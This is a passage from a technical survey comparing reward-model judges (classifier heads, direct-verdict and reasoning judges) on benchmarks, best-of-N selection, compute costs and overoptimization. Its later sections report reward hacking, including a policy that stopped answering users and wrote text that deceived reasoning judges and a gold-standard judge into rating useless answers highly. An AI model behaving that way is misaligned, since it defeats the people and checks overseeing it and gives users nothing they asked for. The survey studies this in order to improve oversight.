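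The result casts some doubt on the idea that more preference data will make heads generalize. *Reward Auditor* adds to that doubt, since it found six significant drops for this head and none for the older one. But the older head has more than three times as many parameters, and some of Claude's verdicts may be wrong. The experiment shows large differences among heads, but it doesn't show how a reasoning judge would do on the same cases because it included no generative judges.

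### Benchmark standings and what distorts them

Huang and colleagues note that most of the top judges on the original RewardBench were classifier heads. But the judges in such rankings differ in backbone, data and computation, and a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares generative judges of about 7 billion parameters on RewardBench and three harder benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 are lower because most of its questions require choosing the best of four answers. The table gives accuracies on mathematics for a prompted model and three trained judges from the same Qwen2.5 family.

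| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 62.6 | 39.9 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| RISE-Judge | 99.3 | 54.6 | 59.8 | 70.0 |
| RM-R1 | 81.2 | 55.7 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| RM-OPD | 87.9 | 54.1 | 64.8 | 75.6 |

RISE-Judge is nearly perfect on RewardBench but no better than the prompted model on RM-Bench. Test pairs may have leaked into its training data, or it may have learned a consistent difference between right and wrong answers that is found only in RewardBench. Unlike rankings of published judges, comparisons that give both judges the same backbone and training pairs offer some protection, because both judges train on any leaked pairs.

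A judge's backbone can affect its accuracy more than any later training. Su and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With only a prompt, it scored 82.5% on RM-Bench mathematics, well above all the judges in the table. A reasoning judge built on such a backbone has already benefited from a much larger model, even if its judge training used no outside rationales.

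Judging skill transferred unevenly between domains in the same backbone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised its RewardBench accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% on mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% on code, which it had not been trained to judge. Its accuracy on safety fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. After joint training on mathematics, code and safety, its accuracy on ordinary chat questions from RM-Bench fell from 59.4% to 58.1%. RM-OPD, which trains a separate specialist for each domain and then uses them to train a single judge, reached 61.0%. Learning to check proofs and programs seems to help a judge with other work that has definite errors, but to help little with conversation.

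Unequal computation also distorts comparisons with heads. Su and colleagues' judge wrote about 4,400 tokens per judgement on average. With the same computation per verdict, a head could run on a much larger backbone, but a comparison that holds the backbone fixed doesn't test this. A developer with a fixed budget would learn more from comparing a small reasoning judge with a large head trained on the same pairs.

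## Choosing the best of many answers

In the accuracy tests so far, the judge ranked answers that somebody else had chosen. In best-of-N, the system returns whichever of N answers the judge scores highest, so it can return one badly overrated answer even if the judge ranks the others correctly. That risk grows with N, at a rate that depends on how the judge's scores are distributed.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a condition for when extra samples start to hurt. Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. A second sample helps if $\mu_c > \mu_w$. With very many samples, only the top ends of the two curves matter, and wrong answers win there if their scores are more spread out. The best wrong score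 catches up with the best correct one at roughly $n^{\star}$ samples, where

$$\log n^{\star} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

For example, suppose the judge's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. The judge then ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, and the turning point is at about 7 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the judge's accuracy on pairs rises only to 73%, but the turning point moves to about 3,000 samples. The formula is a crude approximation and leaves out how often the policy is right, but it shows why accuracy on pairs poorly predicts how well a judge will do in best-of-N.

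The decline also occurs in practice. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples. Earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, as Zhou's analysis of panels would predict.

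### The 2024 case for generative verifiers

Zhang and colleagues used best-of-N as their main test. They trained judges of 2 to 9 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems and had a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write the solutions. Their reasoning judge averaged its score over 32 rationales per solution. When the 9-billion-parameter judge chose the solution, the share of problems solved rose from 73% for a single solution to 93.4%.

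One of their examples shows the kind of error that reasoning can catch. Two streaming services cost $10 *each*, with 20% off for buying both, and one solution gave the total as $8. The classifier head scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning judge calculated the total as $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

The reasoning judge's headline gains are relative to using no judge, and its lead over a classifier head is much smaller. On abstract algebra, which is far harder than the training problems, a single solution was right 37.9% of the time. Choosing with a head raised this to 50%, and the reasoning judge raised it to 53.5%. The judge's lead over the head was 3.5 points there, 3.1 on college mathematics and 0.5 on elementary mathematics, so it was larger where the problems were less like the training data.

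The direct-verdict judge did about as well as the classifier head or slightly better, so most of the advantage came from writing out the reasoning rather than from giving the verdict as a word instead of a number. The implicit reward did worse than both generative judges.

On competition problems, the reasoning judge needed only five solutions to reach the accuracy that the classifier head reached with 32. This doesn't necessarily save computation, because the judge writes 32 rationales per solution, or 160 in total, while the head processes each of its 32 solutions once.

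### Four judges on the same backbones

Zhang and colleagues tested mostly mathematics and scored only whole solutions. Lee and colleagues ran a broader comparison of four judges. Two are heads and two are reasoning judges, and one of each kind scores whole solutions while the other scores steps. Within each experiment, all four start from the same language model.

For mathematics, the judges had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and were trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled every step. They chose among 16 solutions to each problem. Both reasoning judges beat both heads, and the outcome judge did slightly better than the step judge. Among the heads, the step head did better. The smaller outcome head did worse than a *majority vote*, which uses no judge and returns the most common final answer.

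The second experiment used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 domains including law, history, health and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 84,000 training solutions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled their steps. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly when 14-billion-parameter judges chose one of 16 solutions to each question. The last column gives the percentage for a perfect judge.

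| Policy | One solution | Majority vote | Outcome head | Step head | Outcome reasoning judge | Step reasoning judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
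| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The outcome reasoning judge is the most accurate for every policy, 2 to 5 points ahead of the better of the two heads. In each of the 14 domains, it is about as accurate as the other judges or more so. The two heads are nearly equally accurate, so the advantage that step scoring had in mathematics does not appear here.

Lee and colleagues call the step reasoning judge uncompetitive, though its ranking depends on the number of samples. It came last for all five policies when choosing between two solutions, but with 16 it beat both heads on solutions by Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

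| Solutions to choose from | Majority vote | Outcome head | Step head | Outcome reasoning judge | Step reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 72.9 |
| 16 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

Going from 8 to 16 solutions, both reasoning judges keep improving, while the step head stops improving and the outcome head falls by 0.3 points, which is too little to establish a decline. But at 16 solutions the outcome head is hardly better than choosing the most common answer, even though a perfect judge would get 90%. This policy has five times as many parameters as the judges, and its solutions differ from the smaller model's solutions that the judges were trained on. Someone overseeing a stronger model would face both conditions.

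Lee and colleagues also tested the MMLU-Pro-trained judges on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). The outcome reasoning judge did best on the science questions, and both reasoning judges clearly beat both heads in medicine and law. The medicine and law tests used only two policies, because the others did worse than random guessing.

The reasoning judges and the heads shared a backbone, but the judges learned from analyses written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, while the heads learned only from labels. Some of the judges' advantage may therefore come from knowledge passed on by QwQ-32B. Zhang and colleagues avoided relying on a stronger model by having the same model write the solutions and their rationales.

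### Why step scoring fell behind

Lee and colleagues identify three possible causes. The first is that step judges learn to count everything after the first error as wrong, so they reject solutions that recover from a mistake (15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench). Moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter to a 7-billion-parameter backbone made outcome judges better on such cases and step judges worse, perhaps because the larger model learned the false rule more thoroughly.

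An outcome judge could also do well on these cases by recognizing the correct final answer and ignoring the working. To test this, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome judges' performance dropped sharply, so they use the working, although this does not prove they check it properly.

Recoveries are more likely in longer solutions, and step-scoring errors can also accumulate there, as the theorem discussed earlier describes. Across the 14 domains, the step reasoning judge improved less on a majority vote where solutions were longer, with a correlation of −0.61. For the step head, the correlation was only −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 data points. The data therefore support the length explanation only for the step reasoning judge.

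The second cause is noisy step labels. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the step head got worse quickly but the step reasoning judge held up well. Outside mathematics, a language model supplied the step labels, so noise could explain why step heads lose their lead there. It does not directly explain the weakness of the step reasoning judge.

For that judge, the researchers point to how its training data was filtered. They kept one of QwQ-32B's analyses only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. If each verdict matches with probability 0.9, independently of the others, an analysis of four correct steps passes with probability 0.66, and one of twenty with probability 0.12. The filter therefore removes mostly analyses of long solutions. It kept 28% of the step analyses overall and 13.5% in engineering, compared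 with 51% of the outcome analyses.

The researchers measured the resulting shift with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which solution lengths would have to change to match those in the test. The distance was 0.2 steps before filtering, 0.5 after filtering for the outcome judge and 3.1 after filtering for the step judge. Domains with a larger shift showed smaller gains from the step reasoning judge.

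An attempted fix casts some doubt on this explanation. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the analyses and cut the distance to 2.0, but accuracy with 16 solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Either the remaining shift still causes most of the loss in accuracy, or the lost training data mattered less than the rule that one error makes a whole solution wrong.

### Training with less data

Lee and colleagues also trained a separate set of judges on each MMLU-Pro domain and tested each set on the same domain. Compared with the judges trained on all 14 domains, the classifier heads were much less accurate, and the outcome head lost slightly more accuracy than the step head. The reasoning judges lost little accuracy and improved in some domains.

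This experiment mainly tests the effect of having less data rather than domain shift, since the training and test questions came from the same domain. The amount of data fell from 5,750 questions in total to at most 500 per domain, and only 81 in history. The experiment shows that heads need more labelled examples, which matters for scalable oversight because reliable labels are scarce in the fields where people struggle to check the work. The results in medicine and law are more direct evidence about new subjects, and they favour the same judges.

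### What a verdict costs

With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, each head took 0.0005 seconds per solution. The outcome reasoning judge, which wrote ten analyses, took 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long. The step reasoning judge took 0.0306 seconds because it stops at the first error it finds. Lee and colleagues recommend heads when time or computation is limited, and the outcome reasoning judge when subjects vary or solutions often recover from errors.

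A ratio of 114 does not settle which judge to use, because the policy's own writing may cost far more than a head's reading. A fairer comparison gives each method the same total budget for writing and judging solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared reasoning judges with majority voting in this way. The same language model, or a version of it trained to judge, both solves and judges. If the policy writes $S$ solutions, the judge writes $V$ analyses of each, and an analysis is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

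$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

For the trained judges, $\lambda$ was 2. With 32 analyses per solution, one judged solution takes as much compute as 65 unjudged ones, so eight judged solutions should be compared with a vote among 520 unjudged ones.

The judge matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, but the vote did better when both methods used the same amount of computation. The table shows how much more computation the reasoning judge needed than the vote.

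| Model and test | To match the vote | To beat it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH, judge only prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025, judge only prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |

MATH and AIME are both sets of competition problems, and AIME is harder. On MATH, the vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and using more compute for judging was worthwhile only beyond that point. The judge helped most where the vote was weakest. Unlike a vote, a judge can find a correct answer that the policy rarely gives. On the hardest MATH problems, the judge's relative improvement over the vote reached 30%. On AIME 2024, its accuracy was nearly double the vote's, even though it was trained only on the easier MATH problems.

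A trained judge also needed up to 16 times less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy. As the compute budget $C$ grew, the best number of solutions rose as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of analyses per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many analyses of each.

### Combining a cheap head with a vote

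Singhi and colleagues did not test heads. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter head with Heimdall, a reasoning judge trained from a 32-billion-parameter model. That same 32-billion-parameter model was the policy. The head alone chose poorly, so they combined it with voting. In a *weighted vote*, each final answer $a$ receives the sum of the scores of the solutions that reached it:

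$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} s(x,y_i)$$

Suppose five solutions to the notebook problem give 32.40 and score 0.6 each, while one gives 36 and scores 0.95. Best-of-N returns 36, but the weighted vote returns 32.40 because the five scores add up to 3.0, which is more than 0.95. The next table gives accuracies in percent with 32 solutions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
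|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N with the head | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote with the head | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

On all three mathematics tests, best-of-N with the head did worse than a plain vote, and the gap widened as the number of solutions increased. Adding the head's scores to the vote improved it on all three and took almost no extra time. The policy spent 1,434 seconds writing 32 solutions, and the head scored them in 1.66 seconds. Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to analyse all 32 twice.

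At equal compute budgets on AIME 2025, the head combined with voting beat the reasoning judge Heimdall up to about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per problem, or 22.5 minutes on one graphics processor. Either limit is roughly enough to write 30 to 35 solutions. At 13.8 minutes, the head's advantage was 15.3%. Above the limit, additional solutions added little and Heimdall did better. The threshold depends on the policy, the test and the sizes of the judges, which were very unequal here. The result is therefore more useful for deciding how to use a fixed compute budget than for predicting how a head and a reasoning judge of equal size would compare.

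Voting requires final answers that a program can match. Research plans and long proofs have no such answers, so voting, the safeguard that made the small head useful, is unavailable for much of the work that scalable oversight concerns. Heimdall's results also relied on a form of voting, so they do not show how well a reasoning judge would do without it. The best evidence on this is still the plain best-of-N comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which the reasoning judge kept improving and the heads levelled off.

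A judge that can solve the problem may not need the candidate answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests this on questions about videos by withholding the candidates and asking the judge to answer alone. In some settings, choosing among candidates was no more accurate than answering alone, and it used more compute. In others, choosing was more accurate, for instance when the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol judged answers on the TempCompass test. The check needs only one extra answer from the judge per question and a small set of questions with known answers. It matters less for overseeing problems that the judge could not solve alone.

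### Finer scores, repeated scoring and separate criteria

All the reasoning judges described above accept or reject a solution. Many prompted judges give a score such as 4 out of 5, but they often give two long, complex pieces of work the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with an average of all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge assigns 60% probability to 5 and 40% to 4, the result is 4.6 instead of 5. This method requires no training and gives a generative judge a continuous score, which a classifier head already produces.

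Kwok and colleagues illustrate the effect with two AI agents that had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One checked its result against the original database, while the other used an altered copy, and its query failed the hidden test. Over 100 runs, a judge with an ordinary five-point scale preferred the correct work 12 times and gave equal scores 88 times. Weighted averages on the same scale ranked the correct work higher 69 times, and averages on a 20-point scale did so 77 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties with coin flips would have favored the correct work about 56 times, so the finer scores contain extra information in this case.

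The researchers then measured the effects of three changes on pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Increasing the number of score levels from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Scoring three criteria separately (whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors) gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for any one criterion alone. Averaging more evaluations reduces random errors but not the errors the judge makes every time, so its benefit levels off.

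Part of the reported benefit comes from how the test treats ties. GPT-5.5 does not reveal its token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had it write an analysis, gave that to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used Gemini's token probabilities instead. Accuracy on a single evaluation rose from 74.9% to 80.1%. However, 10.9% of GPT-5.5's own verdicts were ties, and the test counted every tie as a failure. Breaking those ties by coin toss would raise GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4%, so the finer score did no better here than random tie-breaking.

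The full method also improved the final choice of answers. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%; a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain is three tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, choosing among attempts by three models gave a success rate of 78.2%, against 76.8% for the best of those models alone.

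These gains require many judgements. With three criteria and eight repetitions, comparing every pair among five attempts takes 240 evaluations per task. To reduce the number, Kwok and colleagues first compare each attempt with two others, then compare every attempt only with the few that did best. In a test with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all the pairs raised the success rate to 67.4% but took 13,111 comparisons. The version of the shortcut with the fewest comparisons kept most of that gain, reaching 65.8% with 2,570.

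## Training a policy against each kind of judge

Best-of-N can return only answers the policy already gives. Over many steps of reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to give answers it would almost never have written before, including some that the judge badly overrates.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not afford as many human judgements as they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold-standard judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller classifier heads, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller head and recorded the scores from both that head and the gold-standard judge.

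The small head's score kept rising. The gold-standard score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, a pattern known as *overoptimization*. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. These formulas fit the gain in the gold-standard score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

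The constant $\alpha$ measures how much the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimization counteracts that gain. Each method has its own constants. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain is largest at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

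Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimized against a judge. When the researchers compared the methods at equal scores from the small head, the two curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger heads and more labels raised the gold-standard score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, heads of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold-standard score peaked at almost the same divergence. The similar peak is mildly encouraging for scalable oversight, where the policy may be much larger than the judge, but the experiment covered only two policy sizes.

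In these experiments, the usual KL penalty had the same effect as ending training early. At any given divergence from the starting policy, the gold-standard score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also consider why the gold-standard score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves. When the judge's score rises by one point, true quality rises on average by

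$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of every apparent gain is real. Under this model, optimization produces smaller gains than the judge's scores suggest, but it never makes the answers worse. The answers did get worse, so the judge's errors must violate the model's assumptions, for instance by growing as the answers become less familiar.

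### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If a judge learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality obeys

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

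Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. A policy that stays close to the original can't be very selective, which gives the term $K$. The labels also cover only the answers that people or models compared, at most $2M$ of them. At best, the policy learns to pick the best relevant answer among those, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve improves only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

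Labels therefore have steeply diminishing returns. Increasing $pM$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the second limit by only 38%. A developer should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, since allowing less wastes information in the labels and allowing more risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard judge and classifier heads of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fit closely, with an $R^2$ of 97–99%. They optimized by best-of-N and by reweighting the policy's answers, so the test doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so a label on one answer reveals nothing about a paraphrase of it. Real judges generalize between answers, some better than others, and the formula doesn't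 account for that difference.

### Implicit rewards overoptimize too

In DPO the judge and the policy are the same network, so no separate policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

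As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. Models with a loose KL constraint performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little overoptimization with IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two rewards instead of an ever larger one.

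The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs did not predict the policy's quality. The two had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They were weakly correlated for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer who monitored this accuracy during training would have missed the decline in the policy's quality.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no training pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the dataset contains two labels, one ranking answer 1 above answer 2 and the other ranking it below. The DPO loss is lowest when the trained model also gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for a model that gives them 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on answer 3, which nobody has rated.

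A classifier head can also misjudge an unseen answer, but the error does no harm until a policy produces that answer. An implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so overrating an answer also means being more likely to write it. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Models extrapolate wrongly from some features, including answer length. Length alone explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models than in stronger ones. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, so other features must also be involved.

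These experiments test only the policy that DPO itself produces, so they do not show what would happen if a developer froze an implicit reward and used it to train a different policy. They also measure quality by GPT-4's preference, including any biases it has.

### Direct-verdict and reasoning judges under pressure

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of generative judge in the same way. Their gold-standard judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a broad mixture of instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models as judges. They trained the direct-verdict judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) to output only the score. They trained the reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning,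 and then with reinforcement learning that gave more reward the closer a judge's score was to the gold-standard score.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies against each judge. They used GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier, for up to 1,200 steps. They used probability-weighted average scores as rewards because these are finer than whole numbers. They tested the policies on 1,000 new prompts and scored the responses with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

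All three policies hacked every direct-verdict judge. Most of them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. With larger judges, gold-standard scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty to training with that judge did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tested, which is consistent with the 2022 result for classifier heads.

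Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters again earned nearly the maximum score from the training judge, but this time their gold-standard scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The policy trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still exploited its judge, though less severely than one trained against a direct-verdict judge of the same size.

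When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that sufficiently large reasoning judges had not solved the problem, despite the good scores. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it consistently wrote text that misled judges into rating useless answers as excellent, in more than 100 examples. gpt-oss-120b was already instructed to give very low marks to answers designed to score highly, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

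The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing questions, the deceptive policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind o3 at 92.4%. The other two policies scored lower than the deceptive policy on these questions. On the benchmark's harder technical questions, the deceptive policy scored 39.1%.

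Another experiment used judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. The policy trained with a direct-verdict judge again got worse by the gold-standard measure, while the policy trained with a reasoning judge again improved by deceiving. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, about the same as o3 on both. Training with pairwise verdicts took about six times as long, so the researchers ran it only with 8-billion-parameter judges and the Llama policy.

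The Llama policy had also hacked its reasoning judge. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, could detect the hacking of direct-verdict judges but not this hacking. If people had not read the answers, the experiment would have recorded this failure as its best result. Experiments that compare answers with hidden answer keys avoid this weakness of gold-standard judges.

The direct-verdict judges were generative judges that output a score as text, so the study did not test classifier heads. A head trained on the same labels would probably not have done better, since heads and direct-verdict judges learn in similar ways and policies overoptimized against heads in the 2022 experiments.

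### Similar agreement, different outcomes

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They also varied how the judges learned and how long they reasoned. The table shows each judge's agreement and the later results of the policies trained against it.

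| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-verdict, 14B | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| Direct-verdict, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation stage | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation stage | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium length | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, below the full judge |
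| Reasoning, 8B, short | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |

The 14-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained against it collapsed. Training against three judges with an agreement of about 86 produced three different outcomes. Agreement on a fixed set of answers measures how a judge behaves near the start of training, but a policy can move far from those answers within a few hundred steps.

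Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, and gave them to the 14-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 but the trained judge's only from 87.8 to 89.7, and they did not prevent the collapse. Evidently, a judge that has been given the criteria can still accept an answer that only appears to meet them.

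The length of the reasoning mattered more. The short, medium and full versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies learned to earn high scores from the short version sooner than from the medium one, and hacked it more severely. The short version was trained on about a quarter fewer examples than the full one, which may explain some of the difference.

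Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning failed in the same way as direct-verdict judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs supervision of its reasoning process as well as its verdicts. The results could also mean that a judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning inherits its blind spots, so that an answer that fools the small judge tends to fool the large one too. The policy's high gold-standard score would then partly measure how well the small judge had learned to imitate the large one. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

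Liu and colleagues trained the policy on 32 GPUs and hosted the reasoning judges on another 32. A developer who switches from a classifier head to a reasoning judge can therefore expect the judge to need about as much hardware as the policy.

### Why a flat reward slows learning

Agreement and accuracy also fail to predict how *fast* a policy learns, because they ignore the size of the difference between two answers' scores, called the *reward margin*. In its basic form, reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

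$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers to the prompt. Each answer becomes more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds that average. If the judge gives every likely answer nearly the same reward, the policy hardly moves, even if the tiny differences are all in the right order.

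For example, suppose a policy gives four answers, listed from worst to best. Judge A scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, so it ranks every pair correctly. Judge B scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, so it ranks one of the six pairs wrongly. B's scores have about 700 times the variance of A's, so the policy is likely to learn faster from B.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the judge's scores over the original policy's answers. By this bound, judge A's minimum training time is about nine times judge B's. The proof shows that when the variance is low, both the initial gradient and its rate of change are small. The second result is needed because the gradient could otherwise start small and grow quickly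 once training began.

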